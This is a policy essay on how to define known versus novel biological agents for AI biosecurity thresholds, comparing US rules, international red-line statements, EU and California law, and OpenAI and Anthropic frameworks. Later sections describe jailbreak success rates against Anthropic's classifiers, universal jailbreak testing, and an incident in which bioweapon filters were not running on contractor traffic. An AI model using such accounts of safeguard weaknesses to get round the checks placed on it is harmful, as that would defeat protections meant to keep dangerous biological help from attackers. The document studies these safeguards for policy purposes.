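One test for a known agent is whether it exists in nature. The White House's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which opened the way to ending a 2014 funding pause on certain influenza, SARS and MERS research, used a version of this test. Pathogens circulating in nature or recovered from it did not count as enhanced, "regardless of their pandemic potential". The test is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't measure danger, since smallpox would not count as enhanced. It is also ambiguous for extinct agents such as the 1918 virus. Scientists had recovered that virus's genetic information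 from preserved tissue, but not a live virus, so one could argue for either classification. According to guidance from Texas Tech University, the policy's 2024 successor settled this by also covering the re-creation of extinct pandemic pathogens.

The official select agent list gives inspectors names to look up, but the National Research Council pointed out in *Sequence-based classification of select agents* (2010) that natural variation and deliberate modification blur the boundaries of any list based on names. Official lists also differ. In 2008, monkeypox was a select agent but was missing from the bioterrorism categories of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The top CDC category, which OpenAI uses to illustrate its Critical level, also includes agents that are easy to spread but don't pass between people, such as anthrax, so OpenAI's example is less precise than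 it looks.

**Genetic similarity.** US law makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus without government authority. The U.S. Code defines that virus as one that can cause human smallpox, or any "derivative" of the main smallpox strain that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence. Health officials worried that, on one way of counting, harmless relatives might exceed that threshold, including the virus used to make the smallpox vaccine. The Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) avoided that result by reading "derivative" to mean something people had made from the smallpox virus. The same reasoning would put horsepox outside the law.

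That solution makes the answer depend on how someone made a virus, which an inspector may not be able to tell from a sample. The advisory board had already recommended repeal in 2006, arguing that science did not allow a meaningful definition based on sequence similarity alone. The altered H5N1 strains show why, since they were genetically close to their natural parent but differed in the one property that mattered.

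The current *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous research by what it does to an agent, which it calls a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It bars federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. Six of the outcomes are changes that make an agent more dangerous, such as greater transmissibility or a wider range of hosts. The seventh is remaking an eradicated or extinct agent, so the policy groups the 1918 virus with enhanced agents even though nobody altered it.

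The drawback is that experts have to predict the outcome, and they can reasonably disagree. Under the policy, research has "potential" if relevant experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the categories are so broad that they will hold back work on outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

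The policy, dated July 20, 2026, replaced the 2024 rules but is not yet fully in operation. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and none appears to have done so by early December. Until the guidance and a new review board are in place, a May 2025 suspension stays in force for federally funded work that might qualify. The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. The horsepox project was privately funded and took place in Canada, so the policy would not have stopped it.

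**Availability of countermeasures.** A line could instead separate agents that existing immunity, vaccines and drugs can contain from those they can't. This comes closest to why novel agents are a concern, and two of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy already cover resistance to immunity or treatment. But protection varies by country and year. The United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and many countries hold little, so the same agent would fall on different sides of the line in different member states. A treaty body that published an up-to-date register of agents without countermeasures would also help attackers.

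Applied to the three cases, the five definitions rarely agree.

| Line drawn by | 1918 influenza, rebuilt | Horsepox, remade | H5N1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence in nature | Known, though arguable | Known | Enhanced |
| US select agent list | Listed from 2005 | Not listed | Parent virus listed |
| Genetic similarity | Known | Known | Known |
| Function (2026 policy) | Covered, as an extinct agent | Covered only if it could cause serious harm | Covered, as an enhancement |
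| Countermeasures | Largely containable | Containable | Partly containable |

### What an inspector could apply

Inspectors who check compliance with a training halt examine models, not biological agents, so the line between known and novel only has to sort the scenarios that evaluators write for their tests. This makes the line somewhat easier to draw. The 2026 policy covers research that "seeks" a listed outcome. With a real experiment, experts must also predict what might happen by accident, but evaluators write a scenario's aim into its text.

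The most workable definition combines a list of known agents with a test of function. States would agree on the list as of a fixed date, ideally in the same year as the baseline for measuring uplift, and include extinct agents and altered strains that scientists had described by then. A scenario would count as known if its goal was to produce a listed agent in its documented form. It would count as novel or enhanced if its goal was to change a listed agent in one of the six ways the policy identifies as dangerous, or to create a harmful agent not on the list.

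Under a 2021 list, the 1918 virus, smallpox and the H5N1 strains would all count as known agents. A model that helped novices repeat the H5N1 work would then cross the novice threshold, which closes the gap in the grid. Natural variants are a smaller problem than they seem. In *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, part of the National Academies' 2010 study, the committee judged that a sequence-based system could feasibly assign samples to agents already on a list, although predicting danger from a gene sequence was not feasible.

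The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, and uses separate lists to guide inspections. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists in 2019, the year after an attack in Britain that used one. The delay shows the main weakness of a list, but the general ban had covered Novichok agents all along.

States would still have to update the list as new diseases emerge. A virus that first appeared in animals in 2027 would count as novel until they voted to add it, and would then move from the expert threshold to the novice one. If the halt rule used only one threshold, that vote could start or end a halt, so states should agree in advance on how and when to revise the list.

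### How AI-designed viruses strain the definition

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University posted the first report of complete virus genomes designed by AI. They used Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, reports that the team built 285 of the designs and 16 produced working viruses. All 16 infect only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect people, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data.

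King, Driscoll and colleagues titled their preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They claimed "substantial evolutionary novelty" in the abstract. When Science published the work in August 2026, the title had become *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, without the word "novel". Scientific American reported that the viruses were more than 90% similar to existing ones. The protein chemist Oliver Crook, who was not involved, told Zimmer that they were not radically new because they rely on the same biology as their natural relatives.

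The five definitions classify these viruses differently. They are novel in the sense that they had never existed in nature, but known by genetic similarity if the cut-off is 90%. No official list includes them. By function they would not qualify as dangerous, because they cannot infect people, although some multiplied faster than the natural virus they were modelled on. The countermeasure test gives the most awkward result, because combinations of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to their natural relatives, as CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* describes. That is promising for medicine, but it also means that small differences from a known virus were enough to defeat an existing defence.

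In a commentary that CIDRAP quotes, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned that applying the same approach to pathogens that infect people, animals or plants might produce ones that existing countermeasures could not contain. The experiment is only limited evidence for that. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, notes that the experiment does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

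The combined definition solves part of this problem. It requires a harmful agent, so it would exclude these 16 viruses but include a scenario that asked a model for a dangerous unlisted virus. It works less well when a user asks only for a virus that works and the design turns out to have a harmful property that nobody requested, because the stated aim doesn't reveal the harm. As Hanke put it to Zimmer, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?" Evaluators could reduce this problem by counting as novel any working whole-genome design for a virus that infects people, unless there is good evidence that it is harmless. That would catch some useful medical designs, which is tolerable when the rule only classifies test scenarios.

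Classification is also difficult when a model arrives at a known agent by a new route. Allison Berke of RAND asked in Scientific American whether a model would need specific influenza data to recreate the 1918 virus, or could work it out from a broader set of viral genomes. The virus would be on any sensible list, so the scenario would fall under the novice threshold. Yet a model that could derive the virus without access to its published description would be showing the design ability that the expert threshold is meant to detect. Evaluators should therefore record whether a model had access to that description. If it did not, success should count as evidence about novel agents, even if the agent is listed.

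The 2026 American policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", meaning a listed country, institution or person. Otherwise, the policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the designed agent. A training halt would have to apply earlier, before a model has produced a dangerous design. It would also have to name specialised models like Evo explicitly, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their thresholds for their own general-purpose systems.

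## Which threshold red-line statements and laws adopt

The main international statements on AI and biological weapons do not distinguish novices from experts, or known agents from novel ones. They refer to "actors", "non-state actors" or no one in particular. Because these broad terms leave no one out, they give some support to reading the statements as adopting the novice threshold. But that support is too weak to show that states agreeing to halt training at novice uplift would only be carrying out what many governments and scientists had already endorsed.

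### Red lines from scientists and campaigners

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or breach the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

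"Actors" could mean anyone from a lone student to a government, and "substantially" has no number or baseline. "Design" narrows the sentence most, because a novice who makes a known agent doesn't design anything. Read strictly, that half of the sentence fits the expert threshold better than the novice one.

The half about the conventions is broader but badly worded. Only states can violate a treaty, and it is unclear from the grammar whether the scientists meant AI systems that break the rules themselves or systems that help people break them. The sensible reading is that no system should substantially help anyone do what the conventions forbid, which would include helping a novice with a known agent.

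The signatories called for governments to prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach the lines, to register large training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on national rules that meet a shared standard. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line, which is close to the rule-out standard. But the statement is not binding, and its signatories did not speak for their governments.

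The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It names engineered pandemics as a danger but sets no threshold. One example of a possible red line in the organisers' explanatory material would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. This is a very low threshold, since a good textbook also facilitates weapons development.

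The Global Call organisers' example on AI systems that copy or improve themselves would prohibit both developing and deploying them, while their example on weapons mentions only deployment. These are illustrations, so the difference may be an accident of drafting, but citing the Global Call in support of a training halt at a biological threshold goes beyond its text. The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the call, includes a separate section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the unacceptable risks in its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaigners asked for.

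### What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is the closest that a large group of governments has come to a biological threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, but not China. The ministers recognised that an AI model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" who wanted to make, obtain or use a chemical or biological weapon. Help with "advancing" any of those steps would be enough.

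OpenAI's novice threshold also uses the word "meaningful", but it requires help that enables a novice to create a threat, whereas under the Seoul wording it is enough to help somebody advance towards one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with chatbots tended to get further through the tasks but were no more likely to finish them. If that pattern is real, such help could count under the Seoul wording but not under OpenAI's.

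However, the statement doesn't restrict anything. The ministers were discussing how governments might define thresholds later, and they described a capability that could be dangerous "in context and without appropriate mitigations". If a model had that capability, governments would have a reason to look at its safeguards.

The day before, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme, it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitment covers training as well as release, but it doesn't mention biological weapons, and each company chooses its own thresholds. OpenAI could satisfy it with its own policy, which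 requires a stop in training only at the Critical level.

### The 2026 summit and the United Nations

Governments have added little since. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February, opens with the aim of sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Companies made two further promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes as voluntary.

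The UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI on September 23, 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued there that AI makes dual-use expertise more accessible in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. That argument fits both the novice and expert thresholds, because expertise becomes more accessible to a student who gets a virologist's advice and to a well-funded team that no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist.

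The meeting also showed how far states are from agreeing on any threshold. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China, but it concerns AI incidents. In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected. The draft concerns non-military uses of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so it is unlikely to include a rule about weapons.

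### The Biological Weapons Convention

The only binding treaty on the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Under Article I, states agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban applies regardless of an agent's origin or method of production, and it also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

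The Biological Weapons Convention judges an agent by its purpose. A known agent made for an attack is illegal, and a novel one made for vaccine research may be legal. The same rule applies to an agent designed with AI and one found in a soil sample. This is a sound way to ban weapons, because an attacker can't escape the ban by inventing something new. It doesn't help choose between the novice and expert uplift thresholds, because it covers known and novel agents equally. The disputed H5N1 experiments of 2011 had a peaceful purpose, so the Convention didn't settle whether scientists should have done them.

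The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose is hard to apply to a general AI model. OpenAI and nearly all of its customers don't intend its models to be used in weapons. A model isn't a biological agent and isn't designed to use one, so Article I does not prohibit training it, even far past the expert threshold. Article IV is more useful because it obliges each state to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory. A government could cite that duty to justify regulating AI models, but it would have to take the threshold from another source.

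### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. It defines that risk to include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from design to use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats both phrases almost word for word.

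The novice threshold roughly corresponds to the worry about lower barriers to entry, and the expert threshold to the worry about greater impact. But neither company's threshold clearly covers a model that helps specialists spread a known agent more widely, which would raise the impact without involving anything novel. Still, the Code comes closest of all these texts to naming both dangers, and it gives neither priority.

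The Code leaves the exact levels to the companies. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. A developer that already treats its models as past the novice threshold in biology therefore needs a higher tier, and OpenAI's is the expert threshold.

Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The Code is the only text in force here that connects biological risk to continued training. The condition is loose, though, because each company judges acceptability itself, subject to the European Commission's supervision, and can count its safeguards in its favour. In its summary of how it complies, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high until it has reduced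 them, but it says only that it may approve continued development when the risks are acceptable.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists that a model could do so include "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

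"Expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it, so it doesn't refer to the expert threshold. A student who gets a specialist's advice has received expert-level assistance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework supports this reading, since its example of a model at the novice tier is one whose information is "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". The harm required is also modest by the standards of the companies' policies. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe only when deaths or grave injuries reach the thousands, while an attack with a known agent that doesn't spread between people could easily meet California's figure of 50.

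The legislature also included a kind of baseline, which the international statements lack. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can excuse its model by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. This guards against the slide described earlier, in which each release looks like a small improvement on the last.

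Yet SB 53 doesn't forbid training or releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk through weapons. The largest developers must publish a framework that covers how they set and test their thresholds. The penalty for ignoring that framework or misleading the public about it is at most $1 million per violation. California's definition is clearly closer to the novice threshold than to the expert one, but the law mainly requires disclosure.

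### Comparing the wording

| Text | Whom the model helps | Weapon or agent | How much help | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement (2024) | "Actors" | Weapons of mass destruction, or anything the conventions forbid | "Substantially increase" ability | Development and deployment, if governments adopted it |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Non-state actors | Chemical or biological weapons | "Meaningfully assist" in advancing | Nothing |
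| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Not specified | None named | Each company decides | Development and deployment, if safeguards can't keep risk below the company's threshold |
| Global Call's examples (2025) | Not specified | Weapons of mass destruction, or breach of the conventions | "Facilitate" | Deployment, if governments adopted it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Does not address AI help | Any agent without a peaceful justification | Does not apply | Making and keeping agents |
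| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "Malicious actors" | CBRN weapons or materials | "Significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | Development, release and use, until the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anyone | CBRN weapons | "Expert-level" | Nothing directly, but large developers must follow their published frameworks |

### Bills before the US Congress

American legislators have proposed firmer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of the proposals. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

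- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model, so it acts on release.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

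The powers that Transformer describes do not depend on either biological threshold. Which models count as dangerous would therefore depend heavily on how the new regulator designed its evaluations, which could use either threshold or both. Only the SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth looks much like a training halt, and it would slow development without necessarily stopping it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to an article in Reason magazine criticising the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of a list of "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The pause would not require any company or regulator to find that a model had crossed a biological threshold. A biological ability would matter to the permanent ban only if it were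 among the precursor traits.

None of the four proposals is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Does "any actor" mean the novice threshold?

One argument for the novice reading is that novices are actors, so a system that substantially helps them breaches a rule that no AI system may substantially help "actors". A drafter who wanted to exclude novices could have written "experts" or "states". The ministers in Seoul also wrote about non-state actors, and OpenAI's account of its novice threshold is about terrorism by non-state groups.

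However, "non-state" refers to whom someone works for, so it covers experts as well as novices. The Seoul statement refers to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. That definition includes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it had tried and failed to make biological weapons. A similar group today would be much closer to the expert team in Anthropic's CB-2 than to a novice.

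The logical argument also proves too much, because the broad wording, taken literally, implies a threshold below the novice one. If help to any group of actors breaches the line, so does help to specialists who make known agents, a case that neither company's threshold covers. Those specialists are "actors" too, and a model that halved their working time would arguably have given them a substantial ability.

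The scientists in Beijing and the ministers in Seoul could also have borrowed a pair of thresholds similar to the novice and expert ones. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, already put helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat at its Critical level. Its High level covered helping someone with basic training create a threat, but it also covered expert work on novel threats in general, so it overlapped with Critical. The scientists and ministers adopted neither description, so their silence about skill is weak evidence that they meant the novice threshold.

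None of the texts excludes novices, and if a trial showed that a model made novices several times likelier to produce a dangerous known agent, it would be hard to argue that the model had not "meaningfully" assisted non-state actors. The statements therefore support treating novice uplift as a serious danger, but they offer little support for any particular response. The Seoul ministers restricted nothing, the Global Call's example is about deployment, and the IDAIS scientists, who did want to stop development, wrote about "design". A government that cites these texts as an existing commitment to halt training at the novice threshold would be combining the broad wording of some with the strict consequence of another.

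### Would GPT-6 Astra breach these texts?

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology but not Critical. Whether the model breaches each statement or law depends mostly on who has the burden of proof and on whether one judges the model alone or with its deployment safeguards.

| Text | Released without safeguards | Released with OpenAI's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | Breach, because OpenAI couldn't demonstrate otherwise | Arguable |
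| Seoul Ministerial Statement | No breach, though the model may fit the description | No breach |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Breach, because OpenAI's own policy requires safeguards | No breach, if the safeguards are adequate |
| Global Call's examples | Probably a breach, because "facilitate" is so weak | Arguable |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No breach | No breach |
| EU Code of Practice | Breach, unless OpenAI could justify the risk as acceptable | No breach, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
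| California's SB 53 | Breach, if it departed from OpenAI's published framework | No breach, if OpenAI followed its framework |

The IDAIS statement covers both substantial help to "design" a weapon and, more broadly, help with what the conventions forbid. Astra fell short of OpenAI's marks on all four of its tests of biological design, which is some evidence that it wouldn't substantially help anyone design a weapon. But the tests measure the model's predictions, not what a person can do with its help, so they don't show this convincingly. OpenAI has even less evidence that Astra satisfies the broader half, since it has declined to rule out meaningful help with known agents. A strict regulator would find a breach on that half alone, and the same reasoning would apply to every model that a company has treated as High or CB-1 since May 2025.

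OpenAI would answer that the IDAIS line applies to AI "systems", and that a system includes its refusals, filters and monitoring. That reading is reasonable, and it would make a breach depend on how well those safeguards hold up against determined users. But the IDAIS scientists also wanted to prevent the development of systems that breach the lines, and a model in training lacks most of its safeguards. The same model might therefore breach the line in the laboratory and comply with it once on sale.

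Astra comes closer to breaching the IDAIS statement's red line on cyberattacks than its red line on biology. The statement bars systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses, and OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity based on working attacks.

Under current laws, Astra's High rating triggers duties but no prohibition. OpenAI can comply with both the European and Californian rules by assessing the risk, applying safeguards and following its published policies.

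### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on common limits. They frame the issue as how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The post's two principles are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they make "progress beyond successive capability thresholds".

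*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed shared measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity measures general ability, and neither it nor the first threshold is specific to biology, although OpenAI has used biological thresholds for its own models since 2023.

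Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had argued for that yardstick eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training ever better predictors of a very large body of data, and that companies should compare perplexity to inform shared safety standards. He published some of OpenAI's figures as a first step.

To calculate perplexity, a tester runs the model through a text and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. A token can be a word or part of a word. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the average loss is L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity is e^L, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

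Perplexity is a poor measure of what a model knows about biology. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 (a perplexity of 7.389), and one word in a thousand of the test text comes from virology. If the developer removed virology from the training data, the loss on those words might rise by 1, which would nearly triple the perplexity on virology. The average loss overall would rise only to 2.001 (a perplexity of 7.396). Two models with practically the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how much they help a novice or an expert make a weapon. Perplexity also reflects mainly the first stage of training, so it would leave out much of what a model gains from later training or from tools.

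Governments could still use a general measure in a biological rule, for example by requiring thorough biological testing each time a model reached a new perplexity level. This would establish when to test, but not what result should stop training. OpenAI's proposal doesn't go that far. Constantin notes that it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

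Downes (2026), an education technologist, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because the requirement to demonstrate safeguards puts the burden of proof on the developer and applies to progress itself, whereas OpenAI's clearest commitment under the European and Californian rules concerns release. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But the limits have no starting figure and can loosen as safety methods improve, so until someone supplies a figure, they are difficult to distinguish from no limits.

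## The case for a training halt at novice uplift

No law or treaty now obliges developers to stop training when a model crosses the novice threshold, so anyone who wants such a rule has to argue for it on its merits. The argument needs four premises:

1. Novice uplift makes catastrophic attacks more likely.
2. Deployment safeguards will not hold well enough to prevent them.
3. A training halt would reduce the risk that remains.
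4. The costs of the halt are acceptable.

Advocates of a halt have to show that stopping training achieves something that better safeguards or a later release can't. Someone could accept that novice uplift is dangerous and that safeguards sometimes fail, and still prefer one of those alternatives.

### Does novice uplift make catastrophe more likely?

Novices matter because there are many of them. In the earlier example of a country with ten would-be attackers, raising each attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6% adds 0.4 expected successful attacks, and any successful attack might use an agent that spreads from person to person.

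Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August document of the same name, gives the main reason for doubt. Very few people want to carry out such an attack, there are many barriers, and people mostly don't do what they could do. Mowshowitz therefore expects that nobody will use a model for one until well after models make it possible.

He is probably right that there will be a lag, but models will keep improving and reaching more people during it, and a halt agreed after the first attack would come too late to prevent that attack.

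The size of the uplift is a bigger problem for the premise. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models suggested a gain of about 1.4-fold, which does not worry Mowshowitz much. He worries about gains of tenfold or more, and above all about people who could not have done the work without a model. By that standard the trial doesn't support the premise, although it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The known cases of attempted misuse don't help the premise much either, because the users in the cases that CBS News reported were scientists. It is reasonable to believe that novice uplift raises the risk of catastrophe, but nobody has shown that it has raised the risk by much so far.

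### What the safeguards do

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections for the novice threshold. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers screen conversations as they happen and block uses of concern, while more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that yields only one answer is less useful to a novice, who needs correct advice at many points over weeks or months.

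Anthropic's researchers published figures for a prototype of these classifiers in early 2025. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers and 4.4% against the same model with them. With classifiers, the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests. In a later public challenge to defeat the prototype, four of 339 participants got through every stage, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers have changed since then, so these figures indicate what the method can do but don't measure today's protection.

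Before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic blocked only a narrow selection of queries related to biological weapons. The company wrote that it was "no longer certain" that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic therefore used classifiers in Fable 5 to send most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified users when this happened. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback, counting every topic that the classifiers covered.

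This did less for the novice threshold than it might appear to. Anthropic's worry about well-resourced attackers is about experts. A novice whose question triggered the block still got a reply from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable public model and so almost certainly one the company treats as past the novice threshold. The main barrier between that novice and dangerous help was the older, narrower set of safeguards.

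Two months later Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the launch version had a wide safety margin, so it blocked many requests that were very likely harmless. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. It still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so by Anthropic's account it isn't usable for professional biology research.

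The 85% figure measures how much less often the new classifier blocks ordinary users. If the old version blocked 100 biology requests, the new one blocks about 15, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate. The parties to an international agreement that relied on such filters would need the miss rate, preferably from an outside tester.

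Anthropic's answer for researchers is vetted access. At the launch of Fable 5, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry blocks for a small number of people from life science organisations, while keeping the blocks on cyberattacks. It has since announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Vetting should work well at the novice threshold, because a would-be attacker with an undergraduate degree will usually struggle to show a legitimate professional need, but it does much less to stop a specialist who already has one.

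### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's best robustness figures from the Fable 5 launch concern cyberattacks. An outside bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, ran for over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic published no equivalent figures for biology at the launch, and the cyber results are only a loose guide to how well the biology classifiers would hold up, because the two sets of classifiers guard different material.

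Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result is still compatible with a true rate of one every 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Better testers may find them sooner. Mowshowitz concluded from the August Risk Report that the UK institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do, and he doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what is possible. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

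The most serious failure that Anthropic has disclosed involved no jailbreak. In its Risk Report of August 2026, it revealed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a novice attacker. The same fault also stopped flagged conversations from being recorded, which concealed the failure.

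Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations had potential dual uses. This is reassuring, but the result depends heavily on how well one model sorted a very large amount of text, and Anthropic has said that harmful and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart.

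The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A second incident on the same platforms supports this concern. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors had been using models beyond their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for about two weeks without classifiers to block biology misuse. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it.

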